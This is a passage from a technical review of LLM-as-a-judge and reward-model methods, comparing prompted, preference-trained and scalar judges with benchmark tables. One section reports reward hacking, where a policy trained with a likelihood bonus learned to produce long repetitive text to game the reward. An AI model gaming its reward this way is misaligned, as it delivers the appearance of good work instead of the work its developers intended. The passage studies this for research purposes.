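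In an experiment, models learned to prefer a few responses that agreed with a statement over a few that disagreed. On paraphrases of those responses, the scalar models were right every time and the implicit models about 2% of the time. The results on realistic data were less one-sided. These are averages over six backbones with 1 to 8 billion parameters:

| Training data | Test data | Scalar reward model | Implicit reward model |
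|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Similar pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Similar pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Other mathematics pairs | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit models performed worse when the wording changed, but after training on chat they scored 10 points higher on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues do not establish the reason.

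All of these implicit models were trained on preferences. The theorem describes how this training changes scores, so it does not show that the log-probability of a model without it is a poor judge. The dependence on exact wording probably does carry over, since the score is a sum over particular tokens in both cases. Their finding that implicit models can judge solutions they can't produce does not carry over. Models trained to tell valid round trips through a network from invalid ones were right on 99.3% of test pairs but couldn't produce a single valid trip. This is possible because an implicit model's score measures a change from the starting model, whereas the endogenous reward has no starting model to subtract. Without weights, the endogenous reward ranks a correct solution above a wrong one only if the model is more likely to write the correct one.

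The same limit applies when the score becomes a training reward. Without other constraints, the policy that maximises expected log-probability always writes the response that is most probable under the original model. Training on this reward can still help a model whose samples are erratic. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a frozen copy of itself as the judge, and its average on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. But the weight on token h in this experiment was 0.95^(h−1), so the 200th token counted for less than a ten-thousandth of the first. The final answer in a solution of that length therefore had almost no effect on the score.

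The choice of model is another reason for caution. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) cites work in which Qwen-Math models improved even when their rewards were random, and Li and colleagues did not include a random-reward control.

Averaging log-probability per token instead of summing it removes the preference for short responses but creates a different problem. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on requests whose constraints a program can check, such as including exactly five numbers. They then added a bonus for responses that the original model found probable given the request alone. GPT-5.6 Sol rated response quality from 1 to 10.

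| Training reward | Constraints met | Quality | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 22.2% | 3.98 | 485 |
| Constraint checks | 41.4% | 2.16 | 152 |
| Checks and likelihood bonus | 36.8% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| Checks and bonus within a range | 28.8% | 4.01 | 550 |

With the direct bonus, the policy learned to repeat itself, because repeated text is easy to predict. The bonus was not the only cause of the low quality, since quality fell nearly as far with the constraint checks alone. Adding the bonus replaced very short answers with long, repetitive ones.

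The method in the last row rewards responses whose likelihood falls within a range. The original model answers each request with and without the constraint, and the likelihoods of those two answers set the range. A response within the range earns a fixed bonus if it meets at least one constraint, and a response above the range earns nothing. Yoon and colleagues also tried using a prompted judge, built on the same starting model, to decide the bonus. The likelihood range led to higher quality than the prompted judge for an 8-billion-parameter Tülu model (5.23 against 4.64) but lower quality for Qwen3-4B with reasoning (4.95 against 5.23).

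### Using a second model's probabilities

A model's own probabilities may reflect its tendencies, and one remedy is to use another model's probabilities instead. Gorbett and Shirazi reward a policy when a separate, frozen verifier assigns a high probability to the policy's response, a signal they call cross-model entropy. They trained models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on UltraFeedback prompts without the preference labels. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared the trained models' responses with those of the starting models on 805 prompts.

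The trained models won between 52.5% and 71.4% of these comparisons, counting each tie as half a win. The gains were clear for models that were not yet instruction-tuned. The two instruction-tuned models won 52.5% and 53.3%, less than two standard errors above 50%. Gorbett and Shirazi also write that their method matches DPO on an OLMo model, but it won only 44.0% of comparisons against the DPO version, clearly below 50%.

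The most useful experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with different verifiers. A verifier with random weights already produced a 55.8% win rate over the starting model. The rate was 63.0% with Qwen2.5-0.5B as its own verifier and 70.0% with a larger Gemma model. So a model's own probabilities contain some useful signal, and those of a more capable model contain more. But a policy rewarded this way learns to write what the verifier would write. The method therefore improves the policy as long as the verifier writes better than the policy, but it helps little in judging responses from a model stronger than the verifier.

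In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem of typicality by scoring a reference answer known to be good. The policy writes its reasoning, and the reward is the log-probability it then gives to that answer. On mathematics with checkable answers, this worked at least as well as rewarding correct final answers. On long-form answers, it only matched ordinary fine-tuning on the references, and the written reasoning shrank to almost nothing. The method also needs a reference answer for every training prompt, which the endogenous reward was meant to make unnecessary.

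## The same model before and after preference training

In many of the comparisons so far, the prompted and trained judges had different backbones. Li and colleagues avoided this in *EnGRICH* (October 2026) by comparing the same models before and after training, as Mahan and colleagues had done in 2024 with a single Llama model. They tested Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B as pairwise judges, trained each in several ways, and retested them on the same pairs. Reinforcement learning on preference labels raised average accuracy by 3 to 4 points. Other experiments that compared the same model before and after training found gains of nearly 10 points on weaker backbones and none on a stronger one.

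### Two backbones and 60,000 pairs

The prompt contains a conversation, two responses, and instructions to write a concise analysis of the responses' strengths and weaknesses, followed by "A" or "B". Li and colleagues turned off Qwen's thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before it answers. They froze the original weights and trained only a LoRA adapter, a set of small matrices added to the model's layers.

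The training data are 60,000 preference pairs. For 12,000 of them, from the HelpSteer3 dataset, human annotators also wrote why they preferred one response. The other 48,000 record only the preferred response, and cover general assistance, mathematics, code, safety, instruction following and writing.

The table compares the untrained judges with the same models after three kinds of training. "Critiques" means fine-tuning on the 12,000 human critiques. "Verdicts" means reinforcement learning on all 60,000 pairs, with a reward only for choosing the labelled winner. "EnGRICH" is the paper's method, which also rewards good critiques. All figures are percentages.

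| Test set | Qwen3-4B, untrained | Critiques | Verdicts | EnGRICH | Gemma3-12B, untrained | Critiques | Verdicts | EnGRICH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 72.1 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 77.1 | 71.3 | 74.3 | 75.8 | 77.7 |
| RewardBench 2 | 52.3 | 46.2 | 62.3 | 65.4 | 44.1 | 52.9 | 55.6 | 59.9 |
| RM-Bench | 69.9 | 65.1 | 73.8 | 75.1 | 65.8 | 66.5 | 72.6 | 74.7 |
| SCAN | 75.7 | 72.2 | 74.6 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 75.7 | 75.2 | 78.3 |
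| HREF | 52.1 | 57.0 | 56.2 | 62.6 | 57.8 | 61.7 | 64.3 | 66.9 |
| LitBench | 62.8 | 60.5 | 63.3 | 65.7 | 67.0 | 63.8 | 66.7 | 69.6 |
| WQ-Arena | 55.5 | 56.6 | 56.1 | 61.2 | 59.6 | 61.5 | 61.9 | 65.2 |
| Average | 62.9 | 61.4 | 65.9 | 69.2 | 63.1 | 65.2 | 67.4 | 70.3 |

(SCAN covers human preferences across many kinds of task, HREF covers instruction following, and LitBench and WQ-Arena cover writing.)

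Fine-tuning on critiques made the Qwen judge worse on average, lowering its score by 6.1 points on RewardBench 2 and 4.7 on RM-Bench. Mahan and colleagues found a similar loss on unfamiliar data when a judge was trained on explanations it had not written. But the fine-tuned judges were trained on a fifth of the pairs and at a learning rate 20 times as high, so this isn't a fair test of fine-tuning against reinforcement learning.

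Li and colleagues also tried DPO on the model's own right and wrong judgments, as Mahan and colleagues had done. This brought the averages to 65.8% for Qwen and 66.9% for Gemma, close to the results of reinforcement learning.

### Where the gain lies

Reinforcement learning on verdicts raised Qwen's score on RewardBench 2 by 9.9 points and Gemma's by 11.5. That test set accounts for almost half of Qwen's total gain and more than a third of Gemma's. Without it, the average gain falls from 3.0 points to 1.9 for Qwen and from 4.3 to 3.1 for Gemma.

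The scoring rule explains part of this. Each RewardBench 2 item has one good response and three worse ones, and the judge gets credit only if it prefers the good one to all three. If the comparisons were independent, a judge that got 80.6% of them right would get 0.806³, or 52.3%, of the items right. Raising single-comparison accuracy to 85.4% would raise the item score to 62.3%. So Qwen's 10-point gain could correspond to a gain of about 5 points per comparison, which is much closer to its gains on HelpSteer3, RM-Bench and HREF. The comparisons aren't independent, because they share a response, but the rule still magnifies improvements.

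After reinforcement learning on verdicts, Qwen judged seven fewer of SCAN's 626 pairs correctly, and Gemma five fewer. Even if the trained and untrained versions of a judge differed in correctness on only 60 pairs, the standard error of the difference would be about eight pairs, more than either drop. Gemma's drop of 0.4 points on LitBench is also well within sampling error. This training therefore appears not to have helped on SCAN, but there is no good evidence that it did harm.

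The LitBench result is more surprising because accuracy on the test set changed by only +0.6 points for Qwen and −0.4 for Gemma, even though 6,000 of the training pairs came from LitBench's own training set.

Li and colleagues judged pairs in both orders only on LitBench, so reduced position bias may account for some of the gains elsewhere. In the 48,000 pairs without critiques, the better response came first as often as second, so a judge that favoured one position would have lost reward during training. The untrained judge had no such correction. The design can't separate a reduction in bias from an improvement in recognising quality.

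### What a verdict teaches

For plain reinforcement learning on verdicts, Li and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares a judge's attempts with one another. For each pair of responses, the model writes eight judgments. A judgment gets a reward of 1 if it picks the labelled winner, 0 if it picks the loser, and −1 if it doesn't follow the required format. Its advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the eight. Training raises the probability of the tokens in judgments with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative advantage.

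In the example of the 150 km drive, response A correctly gives 2 hours 30 minutes and response B gives 2 hours 50 minutes. If six of the eight judgments choose A, the average reward is 0.75. Each of the six correct judgments then has an advantage of +0.25, and each of the two wrong ones has an advantage of −0.75. If all eight choose A, or all eight choose B, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the pair.

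The reward does not depend on the reasons given in a judgment. For example, a judgment with the correct explanation that 2.5 hours is not 2 hours 50 minutes and a judgment in favor of A because it is "clearer" both receive a reward of 1, so training makes both kinds of critique more likely.

A guess between two responses is right half the time. If a judge recognises the deciding difference in half the pairs and guesses on the rest, it is right on 75% of pairs, and a third of its correct verdicts are guesses. A guess at an open-ended mathematics problem is almost never right, so a correct answer there is much better evidence of sound reasoning than a correct verdict on a pair.

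*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* measured how often correct verdicts come with poor critiques. On HelpSteer3, the rate was 26.1% for a prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% for a prompted Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 44.2% for a 7-billion-parameter judge trained by reinforcement learning. In mathematics, correct answers very rarely came with poor reasoning.

These rates depend on the definition of a poor critique. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the decisive arguments from the judge's critique and the human annotator's, and the judge's critique failed if the two sets overlapped too little. This method was right on 92% of 49 hand-labelled critiques. But a judge can have a good reason that the annotator did not mention, so some of the critiques that failed may have been sound.

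EnGRICH adds a reward for the critique. One helper model lists up to five points that a good critique of the pair should make. A second checks the judge's critique and labels each point as matched, missing or incorrect. For m matched, u missing and e incorrect points, the reward for a correct verdict is

1 + 0.5 × 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A wrong verdict still earns 0, so a good critique can never compensate for choosing the wrong response.

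For the driving pair, the two points on the list might be that B converts the decimal wrongly and that A's time is correct. A critique that makes both points scores 1.5, while "A is clearer" scores 1. The model can now learn from a pair even when all eight verdicts are right. When all eight are wrong, the model revises one judgment using the labelled points, without being given the correct verdict. If the revision chooses the right response, it replaces the original for training.

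With this method, both backbones improved on all seven test sets, including SCAN and LitBench. When Li and colleagues removed the critique reward from Gemma's training but kept the revisions, average accuracy fell from 70.3% to about 68.2%, and the share of correct verdicts with poor critiques rose from 17.1% to 25.8%.

The critique reward helps only if the lists of points are good. The helper that writes them normally keeps learning while the judge trains. When Li and colleagues froze the helper, Gemma averaged 66.7%, slightly below the 67.4% from verdicts alone.

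EnGRICH's full gain does not isolate what preference labels add, because the helpers learned from the 12,000 human critiques, which a much larger model, Qwen3.7-Max, turned into lists of points and labelled examples. The column for verdicts alone is the cleaner comparison. Li and colleagues report one score per method, with no spread over repeated training runs, so differences of a point or less between methods mean little.

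### A stronger backbone that gained nothing

Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) ran a similar comparison in *C2*, with three training runs per method. They started from Tulu3-8B-SFT, which had been through supervised fine-tuning but not its developers' later training stages, and the much stronger Qwen3-8B. They trained each model with GRPO on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, giving a reward for the right verdict and a small one for the right format. The judges wrote an analysis and then a verdict, both before and after training.

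| Test set | Tulu3-8B-SFT, untrained | Verdicts | C2 | Qwen3-8B, untrained | Verdicts | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 67.2% | 73.7% | 77.2% | 89.1% | 89.8% | 91.8% |
| RM-Bench | 56.1% | 64.9% | 65.6% | 80.1% | 81.3% | 87.8% |
| RewardBench 2 | 35.2% | 45.6% | 50.7% | 69.7% | 67.6% | 71.0% |
| JudgeBench | 22.7% | 35.8% | 39.8% | 60.9% | 60.1% | 63.5% |
| Average | 45.3% | 55.0% | 58.3% | 75.0% | 74.7% | 78.5% |

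The Tulu judge gained almost 10 points on average from verdicts alone. The Qwen judge gained slightly on two test sets and lost slightly on two, so its average stayed about the same. Its fall on RewardBench 2, from 69.7% to 67.6%, is about two standard errors based on the spread between runs, but three runs are too few to estimate that spread well. The result is good evidence that the training did not help Qwen3-8B much, but the evidence that it did harm is weak.

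Some of Tulu's gain probably comes from more consistent verdicts. JudgeBench, like Singh and colleagues' experiment, counts a pair as correct only if the judge picks the better response in both orders. The untrained Tulu judge scored 22.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so its verdicts must often have changed with the order. Training could raise that score considerably just by making the verdicts less dependent on order.

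*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* supplies another case with a weak backbone. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B averaged 52.1% over seven test sets when prompted, and 61.6% after reinforcement learning on the verdicts of 164,000 pairs. Adding the paper's critique reward brought a further 1.9 points. (The main results print a larger gain, with an average of 64.8%, but the seven scores in that row average 63.4%.)

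All these experiments include RewardBench 2, so its scores show how the gain from verdicts varies with the starting point.

| Backbone | Training pairs | Untrained | After training on verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 164,000 | 30.5% | 54.4% |
| Tulu3-8B-SFT | 5,000 | 35.2% | 45.6% |
| Gemma3-12B | 60,000 | 44.1% | 55.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking off | 60,000 | 52.3% | 62.3% |
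| Qwen3-8B | 5,000 | 69.7% | 67.6% |

The weakest judge gained the most from preference training, and the strongest, Qwen3-8B, gained nothing. Qwen3-8B may already have been able to do most of what it could learn from 5,000 general-purpose pairs labeled by GPT-4. This is more likely than a shortage of data, which can't be the whole explanation because the same pairs raised Tulu by 10 points.

A model with a high starting score can still improve with training. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scores 61.5% on RewardBench 2 when prompted, and RM-R1 and RRM, two published judges trained from it with verdict rewards, score 72.6% and 73.4%. Different data or longer training might therefore have improved Qwen3-8B too.

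C2, Kawabata and Sugawara's own method, got more out of the same preference labels. It trains the judge to use rubrics, which here are short lists of yes/no questions about the responses. The untrained model writes 16 rubrics for each pair, and its own verdicts show which ones help. The measure is the margin,

ln P(labelled winner) − ln P(labelled loser)

A rubric is helpful if it raises the margin and leaves it above zero, and misleading if it lowers the margin and leaves it below zero. For example, if the margin is −0.4 without a rubric, a rubric that raises it to 0.9 is helpful and one that lowers it to −1.2 is misleading.

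One copy of the model then learns by DPO to write helpful rubrics. Another learns by GRPO to judge the pair of responses and to classify the rubric it received as helpful or not. After training, if the judge classifies a rubric as misleading, it ignores the rubric and judges the pair again without one.

This raised Qwen3-8B's average to 78.5%, 3.5 points above the untrained model. Most of the gain came from RM-Bench, where the score rose by 7.7 points, compared with only 1.3 on RewardBench 2. The method generates about 2.4 times as many tokens as the judge trained on verdicts. On RewardBench, that judge remained about 2 points behind even when it used the same amount of computation to take a majority vote. Kawabata and Sugawara did not give rubrics to the untrained Qwen3-8B, so their results can't show how much of the gain rubrics would have produced without training.

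### How much data opens a large gap

The training sets in these experiments are small compared with those used to train the best scalar reward models. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained scalar models on 26 million preference pairs with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. Several backbones were Qwen3 models, including the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions.

At the other end of the range, Wu and colleagues used about 20,000 pairs to train F/S-RM, their fast-and-slow reward model, on the same two Qwen3 sizes. They first trained its one-token verdict by raising the probability of the labelled winner relative to the loser. They then added the word "tie" to the prompt as a signal to reason before answering, and trained this reasoning mode on verdicts with GRPO.

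The next table lists these judges alongside the controlled results. It draws on different papers, so the prompts, length limits and training methods differ as well as the amount of data.

| Judge | Preference pairs | RM-Bench | RewardBench 2, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B** | | | |
| Untrained, thinking off (Li and colleagues) | 0 | 69.9% | 52.3% |
| Trained on verdicts | 60,000 | 73.8% | 62.3% |
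| EnGRICH | 60,000 | 75.1% | 65.4% |
| F/S-RM, one-token verdict | 20,000 | 77.7% | – |
| F/S-RM, with reasoning | 20,000 | 84.6% | – |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, scalar | 26 million | 81.6% | 77.1% |
| **Qwen3-8B** | | | |
| Untrained, with analysis (Kawabata and Sugawara) | 0 | 80.1% | 69.7% |
| Trained on verdicts | 5,000 | 81.3% | 67.6% |
| C2 | 5,000 | 87.8% | 71.0% |
| F/S-RM, one-token verdict | 20,000 | 80.3% | – |
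| F/S-RM, with reasoning | 20,000 | 88.2% | – |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, scalar | 26 million | 82.6% | 79.3% |

(RewardBench 2 has a sixth category, on ties, which neither Li and colleagues nor Kawabata and Sugawara used. The Skywork scores here are averages of the other five. With ties, they are 75.5% and 78.2%.)

On Qwen3-4B, the scalar model leads the untrained judge by 11.7 points on RM-Bench and 24.8 on RewardBench 2. Training the judge on verdicts for 60,000 pairs closed about a third of the first gap and two fifths of the second. The scalar model was trained on more than 400 times as many pairs.

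On Qwen3-8B, the scalar model leads the untrained prompted judge by only 2.5 points on RM-Bench. Earlier comparisons found a lead of 11 to 15 points because they used lower scores for the prompted judge. Kawabata and Sugawara's judge probably scored higher because it wrote a longer analysis. The lead on RewardBench 2 is still 9.6 points, so its size depends on the test set as well as on how the prompted judge works.

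With reasoning, F/S-RM beats the scalar models on RM-Bench after training on less than a thousandth as many pairs. On the other two test sets Wu and colleagues used, the 8-billion-parameter F/S-RM scores slightly lower than the scalar model, with 91.9% against 93.7% on RewardBench and 72.4% against 73.4% on JudgeBench. The scalar model does not reason, so a large preference dataset and reasoning at judging time seem partly interchangeable.

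In Wu and colleagues' tests, the 8-billion-parameter model took about 0.12 seconds to give a one-token verdict and 27 seconds to give one with reasoning. Their hybrid mode, which uses reasoning only when the first token's probabilities indicate uncertainty, matched the accuracy of reasoning every time with 22.5% fewer tokens on average. On JudgeBench, reasoning corrected the one-token verdict in 25.7% of cases but replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one in 18.1%.

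Wu and colleagues also trained a version by reinforcement learning alone, without the one-token stage. On Qwen3-8B, it scored 87.6% on RewardBench and 83.4% on RM-Bench, compared with 89.1% and 80.1% for Kawabata and Sugawara's untrained judge. This again suggests that a modest amount of training on verdicts adds little to this model, although the two papers used different prompts.

The quality of the pairs matters at least as much as their number. Liu and colleagues started with 40 million pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million to train their reward model. Human annotators checked a small part with search engines and other tools. Prompted language models then labelled many more, with similar human-labelled pairs as examples, and reward models filtered the rest.

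Liu and colleagues trained their first model on a small, clean dataset. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs brought no improvement. However, about 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters, on average across six test sets. In a smaller experiment, filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the average by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3.

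Results for scalar models built on Llama-3.1-8B roughly show how accuracy grows with data. An earlier Skywork model, trained on a dataset of about 80,000 pairs, scores 65% or 72% on RM-Bench, depending on the paper. In *GRAM-R²* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026), a scalar model trained on roughly a million labelled pairs scored 76.0%, and the same backbone trained on the same pairs to write its verdict as text scored 79.2%. The scalar Skywork-Reward-V2 model, trained on 26 million pairs, scores 92.8%.

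That last figure is 10 points higher than the Qwen3-8B model's score after training on the same 26 million pairs. The same data and loss can therefore produce different results on different backbones, and a gap measured on one may not carry over to another of the same size.

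## Reasoning, repeated judgments and written criteria at judging time

A developer can improve a prompted judge without changing its weights by letting it reason for longer, combining several of its judgments, or giving it written criteria. With all three, an untrained Qwen3-8B performs about as well as a scalar reward model trained from the same backbone on 26 million preference pairs. An untrained Llama-3.1-8B judge is still almost 30 points behind when given written criteria.

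### Reasoning before the verdict

Jayarao and colleagues measured what reasoning adds to a judge by turning Qwen3's thinking mode on and off. They tested three small models on the four categories of RewardBench, showing each pair of responses in both orders. With thinking off, they also tried several aids, including labelled examples in the prompt, a rubric for each category, and a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

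Each accuracy below is the mean of the four category accuracies. The last column gives the computation the 4-billion-parameter judge uses, as a multiple of what it uses with thinking off and no aids.

| Judge | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | Computation (4B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 51.9% | 67.6% | 79.1% | 1.0 |
| Several verdicts combined | 53.8% | 68.1% | 80.0% | 3.0 |
| Seven labelled examples | 56.4% | 71.8% | 83.6% | 8.2 |
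| Rubric | 52.9% | 71.2% | 84.0% | 1.3 |
| Reference answer | 50.7% | 70.9% | 85.3% | 1.4 |
| Thinking on | 62.0% | 77.9% | 89.7% | 1.8 |

Thinking added about 10 points at every size, but used 2.2 times the computation on the smallest model and 1.8 times on the other two. It also made the 4B judge less sensitive to the order of the two responses. When they were swapped, the judge chose the same response 91.3% of the time, compared with 83.4% without thinking.

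The gain varied widely by category. On the 4B model, accuracy rose by 19 points on both reasoning and hard chat, but by only 3.5 on safety. The rubric raised safety accuracy much more, from 84.2% to 95.3%. It described a proper refusal and warned against refusing harmless requests. A judge can't work out a developer's safety policy just by thinking harder, though it can find an arithmetic error that way.

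Even with thinking on, the smallest model scored 46.6% on hard chat and 48.1% on safety. It failed to give a readable verdict on 7.0% and 4.3% of those pairs, respectively. If those failures counted as errors, the model was right on almost exactly half of the remaining pairs, so it was guessing rather than doing worse than random, as Jayarao and colleagues describe results like these.

Reasoning increases a judge's response time by a larger factor than it increases computation, because a model processes its prompt in parallel but generates its reasoning one token at a time. This is why reasoning slowed Wu and colleagues' judge so much.

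### Why the mean beats the most likely score

Wang and colleagues got an apparently opposite result. Accuracy usually fell when they asked GPT-4o and three 7- or 8-billion-parameter models to write an explanation before giving scores. The way the researchers read the scores accounts for this result.

Suppose a judge scores the two answers about the 150 km drive from 1 to 10, and half notices that response B turned 2.5 hours into 2 hours 50 minutes. With invented numbers:

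- Response A gets 7 with probability 45%, 9 with 40% and 10 with 15%.
- Response B gets 3 with probability 20%, 5 with 30% and 8 with 50%.
- The most likely scores are 7 for A and 8 for B, so B wins.
- A's mean is 0.45 × 7 + 0.40 × 9 + 0.15 × 10 = 8.25.
- B's mean is 0.20 × 3 + 0.30 × 5 + 0.50 × 8 = 6.1, so A wins.

Unlike the most likely score, the mean reflects the judge's uncertainty about B. Writing an explanation first usually removes most of that uncertainty, because the explanation either mentions the mistake or doesn't, and the score follows from it. On Wang and colleagues' scale from 1 to 9, explaining first cut the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores from about 0.8 points to 0.3. For the Llama-3.1-8B judge on RewardBench, judging by the mean gave the right answer on 79.3% of pairs without an explanation and 72.7% with one.

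This doesn't contradict the Qwen3 results, because Wang and colleagues tested models without a thinking mode, and asking them for a brief explanation mainly harmed scoring. When the same Llama judge had to choose the better of two responses, an explanation raised its accuracy from 68.6% to 74.2%, even with averaged probabilities.

Their tests also allow a rough comparison with training, because one of the four models, Prometheus-2-7B, is a judge that its developers trained from an earlier version of Mistral-7B. These are RewardBench accuracies for single-response scoring without an explanation:

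| Judge | Most likely score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, prompted | 62.7% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus-2-7B, trained to judge | 66.0% | 75.2% |

Training added about 3 points here, while using the mean score instead of the most likely score added about 9. A developer who compared the untrained model's mean score with the trained model's most likely score would wrongly conclude that training makes the judge worse.

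### Thirty-two votes and a filter

Sampling several explanations can restore the variety that a single explanation removes, since one may catch the mistake in response B while another misses it. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a judge with this in mind, DeepSeek-GRM-27B, which is built on Gemma-2-27B. It first writes principles, which are criteria suited to the question. It then critiques the responses against those principles and gives each a whole-number score from 1 to 10.

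Voting means adding up the scores from several samples. If three samples give response A scores of 8, 7 and 9, and response B scores of 8, 5 and 8, the first sample is a tie, but A wins 24 to 21. With 32 samples, the totals can range from 32 to 320, so ties become rare.

Some samples contain poor principles or careless critiques, so Liu and colleagues trained a scalar reward model, which they call a meta RM, to filter the samples. It estimates whether a sample's scores agree with the label. The vote counts only the half of the samples that the meta RM rates highest.

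They compared this judge with others built on the same backbone, with as much of the same training data as each type could use. One of those baselines has the name "LLM-as-a-Judge", but it is not a prompted judge. An appendix explains that it went through the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as DeepSeek-GRM, restricted in the second stage to pairs. GPT-4o is the only untrained judge in this table:

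| Judge | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 86.7% | 67.1% | 57.6% | 73.8% | 71.3% |
| "LLM-as-a-Judge", trained | 83.4% | 64.2% | 58.8% | 64.8% | 67.8% |
| Bradley-Terry | 81.7% | 68.3% | 66.7% | 57.9% | 68.6% |
| PairRM (pairwise scalar) | 87.1% | 65.8% | 64.8% | 58.2% | 69.0% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one judgment | 86.0% | 64.7% | 59.8% | 69.0% | 69.9% |
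| DeepSeek-GRM, 8 votes | 87.7% | 64.9% | 60.3% | 69.5% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 votes | 88.5% | 65.3% | 60.4% | 69.7% | 71.0% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 8 votes and filter | 89.8% | 66.4% | 63.0% | 68.8% | 72.0% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 votes and filter | 90.4% | 67.2% | 63.2% | 70.3% | 72.8% |

(PPE Preference contains crowdsourced preferences, PPE Correctness has answers that a program can check, and RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness.)

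The RewardBench scores for the Bradley-Terry model and PairRM may be swapped. In the detailed results, the Bradley-Terry model's four category scores average 87.1% and PairRM's average 81.7%. If the category scores are in the right rows, the Bradley-Terry model's overall average is 70.0%, the same as DeepSeek-GRM's with a single judgment.

Liu and colleagues report that 32 votes add 3.1 points over a single random sample, which averages 67.9%. DeepSeek-GRM scores higher, at the 69.9% shown in the table, when it always writes the most probable next token. Compared with that score, 32 votes add 1.1 points, and 32 votes with the filter add 2.9. Most of the gain over 69.9% therefore comes from the filter, which is itself a trained reward model.

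Eight votes from the trained pairwise judge gave 67.6%, slightly less than its single most probable verdict gave. A scalar reward model gives a response the same score every time, so voting can't improve its results.

The untrained Gemma-2-27B-it, the instruction-tuned version of the backbone, appears only in two side experiments. On RewardBench's hard chat pairs, it scored 59.1% with a plain prompt and 64.0% when it wrote its own principles. The trained DeepSeek-GRM scored 78.3%, and both scalar models scored above 86%.

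Liu and colleagues also gave Gemma principles that GPT-4o had written, keeping only those that had led GPT-4o to pick the labelled winner. This selection used the test pairs' labels, so no developer could do it in practice. Even so, Gemma reached only 68.0%.

The other side experiment asks judges to detect errors in single responses. It measures how often a sound response gets a higher score than a faulty one, where guessing would give 50%. Gemma scored 65.8%, the Bradley-Terry model 69.3%, and DeepSeek-GRM 72.2% with one judgment and 74.4% with eight. Training therefore beat prompting on this backbone in both available comparisons. The prompted GPT-4o scored 74.3% on the error test, about the same as DeepSeek-GRM with eight judgments, but it is a different and probably much larger model.

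### Many narrow checks against one reward model

Repeated judgments can also cover different aspects of a response. Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du (2025), in *Multi-Agent Verification*, wrote ten checking prompts and gave each to Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, making 20 verifiers. One goes through the mathematics step by step, another looks for common mistakes, and another checks only unit conversions. Each answers "True" or "False", and the response with the most "True" answers is selected.

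Their trained opponent was Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar reward model. Eight language models each wrote 16 responses per question, and each method picked one. The table gives the share of correct picks, averaged over the eight models:

| Method | MATH | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | HumanEval (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.0% | 58.6% | 42.0% | 68.0% |
| Trained reward model | 59.6% | 57.8% | 44.3% | 73.4% |
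| Prompted checks | 62.1% | 62.2% | 44.3% | 73.3% |

The prompted checks did better than the reward model on MMLU-Pro for all eight models, and on MATH for seven of them. The averages were practically equal on graduate-level science (GPQA) and code. With 256 candidates from Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, the reward model's picks levelled off at about 61% correct, while the prompted checks reached 69%.

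These results don't show that prompting works better than training. The reward model is an 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama and trained on general preferences rather than on correct and incorrect solutions. Lifshitz and colleagues also used labels to choose the set of verifiers for each subject, based on its accuracy on 64 to 100 validation questions. Oddly, the six verifiers chosen for MATH include a check of unit conversions but neither of the two checks of mathematical correctness.

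Which verifiers are chosen seems to matter less than how many checks are run. Lifshitz and colleagues reran two benchmarks with all 20 verifiers for the four closed models. On MMLU-Pro, the full set averaged 69.2%, compared with 70.4% for the chosen set and 66.4% for the reward model. On GPQA, the full set did slightly worse than the reward model. Repeatedly asking the single best verifier came within 1.2 points of the varied set on MMLU-Pro and 1.5 on GPQA.

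### Criteria learned from 70 labelled pairs

A developer can have a model derive criteria from preference data instead of writing them by hand. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, do this with 70 labelled pairs. Qwen3-32B receives a pair with its label and writes criteria that explain why the preferred response is better. A judge then applies the criteria to the same pair. If the judge picks the other response, Qwen3-32B revises the criteria, up to ten times.

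This produces many overlapping criteria, so the next step picks a varied subset. An embedding model turns each criterion into a vector, and similar criteria get similar vectors. For a set of n criteria with the vectors as columns of a matrix E, the coding rate is

C = ½ ln det(I + EᵀE / (ε²n))

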